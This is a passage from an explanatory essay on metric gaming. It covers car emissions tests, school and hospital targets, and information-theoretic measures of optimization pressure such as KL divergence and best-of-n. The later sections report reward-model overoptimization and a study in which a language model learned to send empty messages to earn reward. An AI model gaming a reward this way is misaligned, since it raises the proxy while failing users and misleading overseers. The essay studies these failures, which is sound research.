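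The laboratory test had already been the basis for pollution limits and consumer labels for about a decade. Most of the loopholes presumably existed all along, but carmakers had much less reason to use them for fuel consumption until emissions rules and taxes depended on the result. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that the EU fines would have averaged €1,250 a car if manufacturers had left their model ranges unchanged. The years before anyone has much reason to raise a metric shouldn't count as rounds of trying to raise it.

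It is harder to tell how much of the later growth came from learning, because the EU began to enforce its limits in 2012 and tightened them until 2015, so stakes and experience rose together. Data on individual models are better evidence. Tietge and colleagues found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a car or gave it a major facelift, presumably because the car then went back to the laboratory and engineers could apply what they had learned. A model updated every four years gets fewer than four such rounds in fifteen years, although a company with many models can use the lessons from one on the next.

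After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Perhaps carmakers had used up most of the loopholes, in which case extra rounds would have gained them little. But they had also met the 2015 target early and did not face the next one until 2020, so the stakes were lower for a while. Tietge and colleagues add that manufacturers may have launched fewer new models before a change of test, that closer public scrutiny may have deterred them, and that buyers were switching away from diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps. We can't tell from the averages which explanation mattered most.

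American experience suggests that a long time to learn how to game a metric does little damage if there is little room to game it. The United States has had fuel economy standards since the 1970s, much longer than Europe. Yet in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Tietge says the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less there than in Europe, and credits independent American road tests. Reynaert and Sallee note that American law is also much more explicit about the test vehicle and the procedure. The stakes may have differed too, but American carmakers had decades to learn, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the smaller gap.

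### Replacing the test

Redesigning a metric forces people to learn how to game it again, to the extent that their old tricks stop working. If a new exam covers the same topics with different questions, teachers who had learned to predict the questions have to start again, while those who had taught general exam technique lose little. AI developers can try something similar by retraining a reward model, the model whose score a chatbot is trained to raise.

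The testing researchers Robert Linn and Daniel Koretz described a sawtooth pattern in American school test scores, which tended to fall when a district or state replaced its test and then climb over the following years. The fall could simply mean that pupils were unfamiliar with the new format. In a 1991 study, Koretz, Linn and two colleagues therefore gave the old test to some pupils in a district that had replaced it. Scores on the new test had recovered by then, but these pupils did worse on the old test than earlier pupils had when it was the official one. They may have tried less hard because the test didn't count, but the result suggests that part of the earlier gain was specific to the old test and faded once teachers stopped preparing pupils for it.

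Europe began replacing its emissions test for cars in 2017 with one meant to represent real driving better. The old and new tests overlapped, so the effect of the change is unusually easy to see. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) compared both tests with fuel records that German drivers entered on a website. For cars registered in 2018, emissions on the road exceeded the old test's figures by 30 per cent but the new test's by only about 8 per cent.

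ICCT researchers had predicted roughly this in 2015, when they said the new test would halve the gap but warned that it might contain new loopholes that would let the gap grow again. The gap in the German records had reached 12 per cent by 2023 and seems to have levelled off in 2024. An earlier ICCT analysis had put it at 14 per cent for 2022, so differences of a point or two don't mean much. Data from fuel meters inside the cars show a larger gap, probably because they cover more company cars. That gap rose from 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 to 19 per cent for those registered in 2023.

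Under the old test, the gap in the German records rose from 4 per cent in 2001 to 37 per cent in 2016, or about 2.2 points a year. Under the new one it has grown by about 0.8 points a year. If the redesign had only forced carmakers to learn a new test, the gap should have grown at least as fast as before, because emissions limits applied from the start and carmakers already had staff skilled at preparing for tests. The slower growth suggests that the new test also reduced how much carmakers could game the results. But by then they could lower their average emissions by selling more electric cars, so they may also have had less need to game the results of petrol and diesel models.

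The new test has worked much worse for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Cars registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more on the road than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more, or about five times the official amount. Díaz and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the formula used to estimate how much of the driving will be electric. A carmaker can lower its official average without cheating in the laboratory by selling plug-in hybrids to people who rarely plug them in. This is still gaming as defined here, because it improves the proxy much more than it serves the goal.

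According to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026), regulators corrected the formula in 2025 and plan another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections. If that draft became law, carmakers would have more time to adapt to an unchanged formula.

Europe now has a better audit measure than it had under the old test. According to the European Environment Agency, new vehicles have had to carry meters since 2021 that record the fuel or electricity they use on the road, so that the European Commission can check whether the official values remain representative. The meters may not remain purely an audit measure, because the Commission is considering a rule that would use their readings to adjust manufacturers' emissions results from 2030. Manufacturers would then have a reason to want the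 readings low, and all the readings published so far have come through them.

### Scoring capacity and duration

Like a score for stakes, a score for capacity should not depend on how the metric turned out. The scorer should first note who produces the number, whether they or someone they care about gains from it, and how much it depends on their judgement or preparation. Essay marks leave more room for gaming than multiple-choice answers, and a test that permits modified cars leaves more room than one that picks cars at random from the showroom. The scorer should also note whether people can see which cases are close to a threshold before the result becomes final, as New York's teachers could. The score should also take into account who checks the number, how often, and what happens to people caught gaming it.

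Another approach is to give a few knowledgeable outsiders a week to list ways of raising the metric without serving the goal and estimate what each would require. Someone reading the European test rules in 2007 could have noticed that they did not forbid modified cars. The outsiders would miss some tricks, especially ones insiders find only after years of practice, so a short list is weaker evidence that the metric is hard to game than a long list is that it is easy to game.

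Errors in a metric don't reliably show people's capacity to game it, because the errors can have other causes. Dee and colleagues cite research on southern Italy that found more manipulated scores in small classes and attributed them to teachers who shirked when copying out answer sheets. Someone rating capacity from those scores might conclude that the teachers were skilled at gaming, when they were mainly saving themselves work.

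The time people have had to learn to game a metric should be counted from when it first carried stakes or from its last major redesign, whichever is later. The record should also include the number of rounds, how clearly people can see the effect of what they try, and which old tricks still work. By this measure, carmakers have had less time to learn Europe's new car test than its age suggests. If a model gets a major update every four years, most cars had been through only one or two rounds by 2023.

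## Targeted metrics that kept tracking their goal

The strongest candidates for surviving metrics come from English emergency departments, two groups of schools in India, and Texas high schools.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

In December 2004 England began requiring hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95 per cent in November 2010. The goal was presumably better care, and the proxy was the share of patients who left the department in time. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) used deaths within 30 days of a visit as an audit measure. The death data came from national records, which emergency staff don't keep.

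Hospitals were under heavy pressure to meet the target. Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12 a hospital that fell below 95 per cent in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, though it received $140 on average for treating a patient. Hospitals installed software that flagged patients as they approached the limit, and most departments employed someone to track how long patients had been there.

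The target covered every hospital, and nobody had collected systematic data on waiting times before 2004, so the researchers had no obvious comparison group. They relied on a large spike in the number of patients who left just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve, as Dee and colleagues did with New York exam scores, to estimate how many patients would have left at each point between 180 and 400 minutes if there had been no target. The data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By this estimate, the target cut the average stay of patients in the affected range by 21 minutes. Those who would have stayed past four hours without the target, but left before then, left an average of 59 minutes earlier.

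Gruber and colleagues then compared deaths among patients who left in the hour before the limit with the number expected for that mix of patients. The death rate within 30 days was about 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, lower than expected. Over a full year the reduction was about 3 per cent, partly because more patients die over a year whatever the hospital does.

Hospitals also gamed the target. Admitting a patient to a ward stops the clock, and the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. Patients did not spend significantly more days in hospital or have more procedures as a result, so many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to stop the clock. The government still paid for them, and inpatient costs rose by about 5 per cent.

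Falsified times seem to have been less common. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and fewer than 1 per cent of the records looked wrong by this test. Someone who falsified times carefully could pass the test, but 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and they could have avoided their fines by falsifying a few more records.

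The fall in deaths might be due to the placeholder admissions rather than the shorter waits. Gruber and colleagues found that waits and deaths fell more among patients with more serious diagnoses, but admissions did not rise more. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet the target reduced deaths by about as much as at other times. In a summary for VoxEU, they say that these comparisons are not causal but strongly suggest that shorter waits explain the fall in deaths.

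A later study of more than 5 million English patients supports the same conclusion. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission. Some of those deaths could have other causes, since people who wait that long have often arrived on a day when the whole hospital was struggling.

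The estimate of lives saved would be too high if hospitals had picked healthier patients to hurry through. But the hurried patients were similar to the others in age and in the share who came by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would if anything make the estimate too low. Departments also had little opportunity to choose, because usually only three or four patients were close to the limit at once. A more important limitation is that the estimate describes what would happen if the four-hour limit disappeared while staffing and software stayed the same. It doesn't measure how much better or worse English emergency care became after 2004.

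### Bonuses and cameras in Indian schools

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested bonuses for teachers in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. In 100 schools, chosen at random, each teacher's bonus depended on her own pupils' progress. In another 100 it depended on the progress of the whole school, and the remaining 100 had no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores in maths and Telugu, the local language, though in the first year only gains above 5 points counted. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of a year's salary.

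The researchers designed the scheme to be hard to game. Outside testers ran the exams, checked each pupil's identity and marked the papers at a central site the same day. A pupil who missed the final test was counted as having made no progress in the first year, and as having fallen back by 5 points in the second, so keeping weak pupils at home didn't help. There was no pass mark, so teachers weren't rewarded for concentrating on pupils just below one. Two cases of cheating were still found in the second year.

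After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils in the comparison schools, and 0.17 higher in Telugu. The average of these gains would move a typical pupil up about 9 places in a group of 100. The researchers also tested science and social studies, which earned no bonus, to check whether teachers had neglected them. Pupils in the bonus schools did better in these subjects too, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations.

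Pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on new questions as on questions from earlier tests. Their gains were also similar on textbook exercises and on questions that presented a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. These results make it less likely that better exam technique explains the rise in all four scores. Classroom visits and interviews suggested that teachers taught more when they were at work, but did not come to work more often.

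The experiment was also a small test of stronger stakes, because a teacher's own results affected an individual bonus more than a whole-school one. The schools had about three teachers each, so a teacher in the whole-school scheme had to raise her class's average by about three points to raise the school's by one. After two years, the individual bonus had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and the whole-school bonus by 0.15. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level and covers only the rewarded subjects, so it doesn't show that stronger stakes produced more learning overall.

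A whole-school bonus in Kenya worked less well. Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that it raised test scores in the short run, but pupils did not keep the gains after it ended. The researchers in Kenya took this to mean that teachers had tried to raise scores rather than produce lasting learning, but Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade after they stop.

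Other Indian schools used a simpler measure and rewarded teachers for turning up. In *Monitoring Works*, Duflo and Hanna (2005) studied 120 informal, single-teacher schools in rural areas. They chose 60 of the schools at random and gave the teachers cameras with a tamper-proof date and time. A child photographed the teacher with the other pupils at the beginning and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on her attendance.

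This proxy would have failed if teachers had found a way to produce photographs without being at school, or had come to school and not taught. Unannounced visits checked for both. Teachers were absent on 42 per cent of visits to the comparison schools and 22 per cent of visits to the schools with cameras. When a school was open, its teacher was as likely to be teaching in either group, and about as many pupils were there. The cameras therefore seem to have given children about a third more days of school, with schools open on roughly 78 days in every 100 rather than 58.

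After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras, and their pupils were 40 per cent more likely to gain places in regular schools. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) modelled teachers' decisions about whether to go to work and concluded that they responded strongly to pay. To earn her full pay, a teacher had to be with her pupils at the start and end of the day. She could still have ignored them in between, but she would have gained little except some rest.

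### Two thresholds in Texas

In the 1990s Texas rated its public high schools by the share of pupils who passed tenth-grade exams in maths, reading and writing. A school's rating depended on its weakest result for any large ethnic or income group, which was nearly always in maths. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, which rose by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. The higher rating, "Recognized", required 70 per cent at first and 80 per cent from 1998.

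Local newspapers devoted full pages to the ratings. A Low-Performing school had to undergo an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure. The state rarely imposed either, but principals believed their jobs depended on their ratings. High ratings brought prestige and a chance at a school bonus of up to $5,000.

Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed almost 890,000 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999 in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*. Their audit measures were later college attendance and earnings at 25, neither of which affected a school's rating. They predicted each school's pass rate from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores, and calculated its chance of receiving each rating as the thresholds rose. They compared year groups in the same school for which these chances differed. This method measures pressure without using the school's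 response, so it avoids the circularity in some ratings of American states.

At the two thresholds, pressure had opposite effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. In schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating, these pupils were 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass tenth-grade maths on time. They were 1.9 points more likely to attend a four-year college, and at 25 they earned about $300 more a year. In schools with a chance of becoming Recognized, similar pupils were no more likely to pass. They were 1.8 points less likely to attend a four-year college, and they earned about $750 less a year.

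The likely reason is that pupils in special education did not count towards the rating. Schools with a chance of becoming Recognized moved an extra 2.4 per cent of their low-scoring pupils into special education, more than doubling the usual rate of about 2 per cent. On average, about 18 of the 114 pupils in a year group at these schools had failed eighth-grade maths, so exempting a few could change the rating. At schools at risk of being Low-Performing, about 93 out of 212 had failed. These schools could hardly exempt all of them, and their pupils instead took and passed more maths courses, including courses beyond the level of the exam.

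When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education, the harm at the higher threshold disappeared. This supports their explanation, though the schools at risk of the lowest rating were also poorer and had many more Black and Latino pupils than the other group. Still, the stakes were probably higher at the lower threshold, where jobs were at risk, and the damage occurred at the higher one. High stakes don't explain this pattern well. It makes more sense if schools took the easiest route to a better rating, which was teaching in one group and exempting pupils in the other.

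The share of Texas pupils passing tenth-grade maths rose from 57 to 78 per cent in six years, but the exams became easier between 1995 and 1998, according to one analysis. Deming and colleagues compared year groups that were all subject to the same system, so they can't tell how much of the statewide rise reflected learning.

### Infant mortality and life expectancy

People often cite infant mortality and life expectancy to show that measured progress can be real. Infant mortality is the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born alive. Life expectancy summarizes death rates at every age. Both have improved enormously over the past century, and people are almost certainly healthier.

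But pay seldom depends on these figures. A health minister may boast about a fall in infant mortality, while the midwife who registers a birth usually gains nothing from it. The figures are more like the Chicago census that Campbell described than the city's vote counts. For the same reason, deaths make a good audit measure, as they did for the four-hour target, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens to a metric under pressure.

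Some officials have had a reason to distort infant mortality figures. The easiest deaths to hide are those in the first hours of life, because someone has to judge whether the baby was born alive. A doctor who records such a death as a stillbirth removes it from the infant mortality rate. Critics suspect that this has happened in Cuba, where the government presents low infant mortality as a major achievement. Cuba has reported an unusually large number of late fetal deaths compared with deaths in the first week of life. Adding the two together provides a check on relabelling, which doesn't change the total. When infant mortality rose in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, the government stopped publishing the rate.

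Life expectancy is harder to inflate by hiding deaths. If officials hid five infant deaths per 1,000 births in a country where people typically live to 75, reported life expectancy would rise by only about 0.4 years. In many poorer countries, estimates of child deaths also come from surveys of mothers, so local officials have little control over the answers.

### Why these metrics survived

A targeted metric might keep tracking its goal because nobody optimized it hard, because there was little room to game it, or because it was so close to the goal that the easiest ways to raise it also served the goal. The four inputs help distinguish these explanations.

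| Metric | Stakes | Agents | Room to game | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour target | High: managers' jobs, $300 fine per late patient | 184 departments | Moderate: hospitals could admit patients to stop the clock | Over six years, with daily feedback |
| Andhra Pradesh test scores | Low: about 3 per cent of pay | About 600 teachers in 200 schools | Small: outside testers and markers | Two annual rounds |
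| Photographed attendance | Moderate to high: pay depended on it | 60 teachers working alone | Very small | Daily photographs for at least a year |
| Texas, avoiding the lowest rating | High: publicity, threat to jobs | High schools near the line | Small: too many weak pupils to exempt | Annual ratings over several years |
| Texas, reaching a high rating | Moderate: prestige, small bonus | High schools near the line | Large: a few exemptions were enough | Annual ratings over several years |
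| Infant mortality | Usually very low | Few people with a reason to distort it | Moderate where officials classify the deaths | Decades, but mostly without stakes |

Infant mortality probably kept tracking its goal in most countries because there was little optimization pressure on it. Weak pressure may also partly explain the result in Andhra Pradesh, where the bonus was small and teachers had only two years to look for tricks. In the schools with cameras, the difficulty of gaming the metric seems more important. The incentive was strong enough to change teachers' behaviour a great deal, but the camera left them few ways to improve the metric without coming to school.

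How closely a metric tracks its goal also depends on what people were doing before anyone targeted it. Muralidharan and Sundararaman describe teachers who divide their time between good teaching and activities that mainly raise scores, such as drilling. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds f₁ to pupils' learning and g₁ to their test score, while an hour of drilling adds f₂ and g₂. If a teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ on drilling, then, ignoring luck, her pupils' learning is f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ and their test score is g₁t₁ + g₂t₂.

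Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 4 points to both learning and the test score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 point to learning and 5 to the score. If a teacher who is already working as much as she can switches an hour from teaching to drilling, the score rises by 1 point and learning falls by 3. But a teacher who spends an idle hour drilling raises the score by 5 and learning by 1. The same test is therefore a much safer target when people have effort to spare.

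Teachers in Indian schools had a lot of room to work harder. A national survey found that a quarter of primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suggest that preparing for exams may be unusually close to ordinary good teaching in India. Either would help explain why scores improved even in subjects without a bonus. If the gains came from idle time, a much larger bonus might do harm, because once teachers had used up that time, they could raise scores further only by taking time from something else.

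The four-hour target is the most informative case about pressure. The stakes were high, and many hospitals worked under the target for years and gamed it. Patients apparently benefited anyway, so the result can't be explained by weak pressure or a complete lack of room to game. The best explanation is that waiting itself was dangerous for some seriously ill patients, and that hurrying them was often a practical way to meet the target. The proxy still improved more than care did, since a patient still waiting on a ward after the clock had stopped might be no better off.

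The lower threshold in Texas is also informative, because schools facing it had strong reasons to raise their pass rates, and the pupils who benefited did better years later. The results at the higher threshold show how much this depended on schools having no easier option. The camera scheme was a fair test of whether a well-guarded metric keeps tracking its goal when the reward is strong, but it involved only 60 teachers, each working alone. The Andhra Pradesh scheme tested only mild pressure. National mortality figures provide little evidence about the effects of pressure, except in the few places where officials cared enough to interfere with them.

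### Why the cases are not a fair sample

Counting the metrics that are still in use and those that were dropped would not tell us how often targeted metrics keep tracking their goal. Authorities tend to retire metrics that have visibly failed. Europe replaced its laboratory test for cars, for example, and New York stopped teachers from marking their own school's exams. The metrics still in use are therefore likely to look better than all those ever tried. However, a withdrawn metric has not necessarily failed. Soviet authorities withdrew the infant mortality rate when it became embarrassing, although it was still tracking something real.

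Reporting creates a bias in the other direction, because spectacular failures are more likely to become famous than successes. Rat farms in Hanoi make a better story than patients who spent 21 fewer minutes in an emergency department. Researchers may never study a metric that works.

The need for an audit measure distorts the sample further. Most targets have no independent check good enough to show whether they worked, so they appear in neither group. An organization that pays for such a check may also take more care over the target itself. In Andhra Pradesh, the project that designed the bonus to resist gaming also ran the tests that could have revealed gaming. A well-run trial doesn't guarantee success, however. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on learning. Looking only at Andhra Pradesh would give a misleading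 idea of how often paying teachers for test scores works.

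## Measuring pressure by how far behaviour moves

The table of surviving metrics rated pressure by what drove it, such as fines and daily feedback. Another way to judge pressure is to measure how far people moved from what they would have done anyway. Information theory provides a scale for this that can describe both pupils asking questions and a chatbot choosing its words.

### Bits of optimization

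In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed scoring an outcome by how unlikely it would be to do as well by chance. You rank all the possible outcomes and find the share that are at least as good as the one you got. If you got the second best of eight, the share is two in eight, or a quarter. Halving the full set twice leaves a quarter of it, so this counts as 2 bits of optimization. In general, a share s gives log₂(1/s) bits, so an outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits.

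Counting every outcome equally makes sense only if all outcomes were equally likely without the push. Otherwise each outcome should be weighted by its probability without the push. These probabilities make up the reference distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adopts this version, in which 2 bits means that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance without the push.

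The score depends only on the ranking. Suppose the possible exam marks are 90, 89 and 20, all equally likely. A mark of 89 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. If the marks were 90, 21 and 20, a mark of 21 would score the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explores a version that accounts for the size of the gaps between outcomes, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make that score as low as you like. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists properties that a good measure should have and shows that no measure can have all of them.

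Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the score does not reflect the number of attempts. One distinguished power, which is observable in the results, from effort, which depends on the amount of searching. In those terms, the bits measure power, and the four inputs are closer to effort.

Luck is a bigger problem if you want to judge pressure. Someone who picks at random from a large number of outcomes will score 1.44 bits on average without having optimized anything. Half of such picks score less than 1 bit, but a few score far more, so one good result is weak evidence of pressure. A better test compares the whole pattern of behaviour with the pattern that would have occurred without the pressure.

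### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, makes this comparison. If q(x) is the probability of an action x under the reference distribution and p(x) is its probability after the push, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

For each action, you divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm. You then average these logarithms, weighting each one by the action's new probability. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

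Take the teacher who starts to grade pupils on how many questions they ask. Suppose one pupil used to ask a question in half of all lessons and now does so in three-quarters of them. There are two outcomes, question and no question, so the sum has two terms:

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

KL divergence can be understood as the average amount of evidence each observation provides. Someone watching this pupil may not know whether the teacher has introduced the rule. If she has, each lesson provides an average of 0.131 nats of evidence for it. After 23 lessons the observer would typically have about 3 nats, enough to turn even odds into odds of 20 to 1. If the divergence were zero, the observer could not learn whether the rule had been introduced, however many lessons they watched.

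KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison, unlike a distance (*Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, dit documentation). A pupil who went from attending three-quarters of lessons back to half would have moved 0.144 nats, compared with 0.131 for the move from half to three-quarters. The divergence is infinite if people start to do something that had zero probability under the reference distribution.

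For a chatbot, p and q are policies. A policy gives the probability that a model or person will choose each possible action. Researchers usually use the policy from before reward training as the reference.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest way to push a chatbot towards a higher proxy score is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. This changes the answers users see without changing the chatbot.

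To work out how far they move, describe each answer by its rank u, the share of the chatbot's ordinary answers that score below it. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The probability density of its rank is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for an ordinary answer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). For the best of n answers, ln u averages −1/n. The result is

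KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last two columns of the table assume that proxy scores follow a bell curve. The ceiling in the final column is explained below.

| Answers drawn (n) | Movement in nats | Chance of beating a fresh answer | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest average possible for that many nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
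| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Movement grows slowly as the number of answers rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew 60,000 answers to see how such strong pressure affects the goal, and this moved behaviour by only about 10 nats.

A stricter rule would be to keep drawing until an answer lands in the top sixteenth. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, accepting only answers in some set moves behaviour by the negative logarithm of the set's probability, which here is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 moves it less because about 36 per cent of the time none of the 16 answers is in the top sixteenth.

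Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each half of the time, and one scores higher. Choosing the best of 1,000 will almost certainly yield the better answer, but going from a probability of one half to certainty moves the model's behaviour by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n, which is usually true of long answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

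### Moving a bell curve

Many social metrics, such as test scores, roughly follow a bell curve. If a push moves the curve up by δ standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged, the movement is δ²/2 nats. If z is a score's distance from the old average in standard deviations, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old is δz − δ²/2. The average of z is now δ, so the average logarithm is δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2.

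A shift of half a standard deviation is therefore 0.125 nats, a shift of one is 0.5, and a shift of two is 2. Doubling the shift quadruples the nats. The curve can also change while the average stays the same. If teachers concentrate on pupils near the middle and the spread halves, the movement is 0.32 nats, the same as for a shift of 0.8 standard deviations.

The same formula limits how far a push can raise the average score. Suppose scores followed a bell curve before the push and their average is now m standard deviations higher. Whatever shape the new distribution has, its divergence from the old curve is m²/2 plus its divergence from a copy of the old curve moved up by m. The second part can't be negative, so raising the average by m requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, and with a divergence of K nats the average can rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Moving the whole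 curve without changing its shape achieves this maximum, and best-of-n comes fairly close.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that no training method can exceed the ceiling if the score's extreme values are no more common than a bell curve's. If extreme scores are more common, the same number of nats can raise the average score much further. With an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, 5.9 nats can raise the average by about 8.1 standard deviations rather than 3.4.

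These limits concern the proxy score, and the answers themselves may have become more or less helpful.

### What a metric reveals about the behaviour behind it

Nobody can list everything that teachers or hospital managers might do, so it is usually impossible to calculate how far their behaviour has moved. But good records of the metric often exist, and how far the metric has moved gives a minimum for how far the behaviour has. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which implies that a number calculated from people's behaviour can't move more nats than the behaviour itself.

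Someone who watches everything the pupils do can count their questions, and so has at least as much evidence about whether the rule is in force as someone who sees only the count. Mroueh uses the same inequality to show that the best-of-n formula is an upper limit.

Suppose that before the rule, a pupil asked a useful question in 40 per cent of lessons, a pointless one in 10 per cent and none in the other half. Under the rule, these shares become 20, 55 and 25 per cent. The teacher counts only whether a lesson had a question, and the share that did rose from 50 to 75 per cent, a shift of 0.131 nats. The full behaviour moved 0.626 nats, nearly five times as far. If the shares had instead become 60, 15 and 25 per cent, useful and pointless questions would have grown in proportion, and the full behaviour would have moved the same 0.131 nats as the count.

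A large movement in the metric therefore proves that behaviour moved a long way, but a small one proves little about how far behaviour moved. In this example, most of the movement that the count did not capture was gaming.

The inequality holds only if people calculate the metric in the same way before and after the push. A teacher who starts to count raised hands as questions can raise her total while her pupils behave as before. Reported air pollution in Chinese cities jumped with the switch to automatic monitors, which reflected the new measurements rather than a sudden change in what drivers and factories did. If markers falsify results by adding points to weak papers, scores rise although the pupils have done nothing different, so the change in behaviour must include the change in marking.

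The reference distribution also has to allow for other trends. Suppose scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations in schools with a new bonus and by 0.2 in similar schools without one. The bonus seems to have added 0.1, which is 0.005 nats. Ignoring the trend would give 0.045 nats, nine times as much. The trend has to be subtracted from the rise in scores before converting to nats, because the conversion squares the rise. Subtracting afterwards gives 0.045 minus 0.02, or 0.025 nats, which is still too high. If the estimate of the trend is too low, the supposed minimum will be too high.

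### Where the number can mislead

Behaviour can change a lot in ways unrelated to the proxy. Suppose a chatbot used to end one answer in 1,000 with a particular sign-off and now ends every answer with it. Even if the sign-off has no effect on the score, this change alone is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is a larger shift than best-of-1,000 sampling produces.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different ways of optimizing. They found that reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher scores, moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for a similar effect. Within a single method, KL divergence gave consistent results.

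One remedy is to measure movement only in the distribution of proxy scores, rather than in all behaviour. This excludes the sign-off, which doesn't change the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a formula also gives the smallest movement that could produce a given gain. Best-of-16 moves 1.84 nats for an average gain of 1.77 standard deviations, which requires at least 1.56 nats, so little of the movement is unnecessary. If a chatbot moved 30 nats for the same gain, most of its movement would be unnecessary.

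### Small movements with large effects

The opposite problem is more worrying, because a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. Suppose a system takes some disastrous action once in a million decisions. A push of only 0.1 nats can raise that chance to about 1.2 per cent, roughly 12,000 times what it was. The pupil who went from asking questions in half of lessons to three-quarters moved further than that. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change and doesn't account for the harm an action does.

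In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Over the whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), they let the model move at most 10 nats from its original policy in some runs and 20 in others. Even 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token, which sounds like a tight limit.

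The model learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the model's shift from its original behaviour came in the first few messages. Once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model would also have predicted more silence, so continuing it added very few nats. With 10 nats the model could keep the conversation silent only part of the time, but with 20 it could sustain the silence.

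Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original model's conversations as better than the 10-nat version's 85 per cent of the time, and better than the 20-nat version's 89 per cent of the time. This was one artificial task with a poor reward, so it doesn't tell us how often such failures happen, but it shows that a policy can change drastically while moving very little per token. Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at total movement instead. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total limit, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average movement per token had fallen.

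### Choosing the reference distribution

These figures are very sensitive to the choice of reference distribution. If a livelier topic alone would have led the pupil to ask questions in 70 per cent of lessons, the teacher's rule moved behaviour by only 0.006 nats rather than 0.131. If a dull topic would have reduced that share to 10 per cent, the rule moved behaviour by 1.19 nats. The largest figure is almost 200 times the smallest, although the pupil's behaviour is the same in each case.

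In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure that ignores the surroundings is a poor guide to how much optimization it took. But someone has to estimate how likely a taco was in each place, and the estimate depends on what that person knows. A control group helps with social metrics because it replaces part of this judgement with data.

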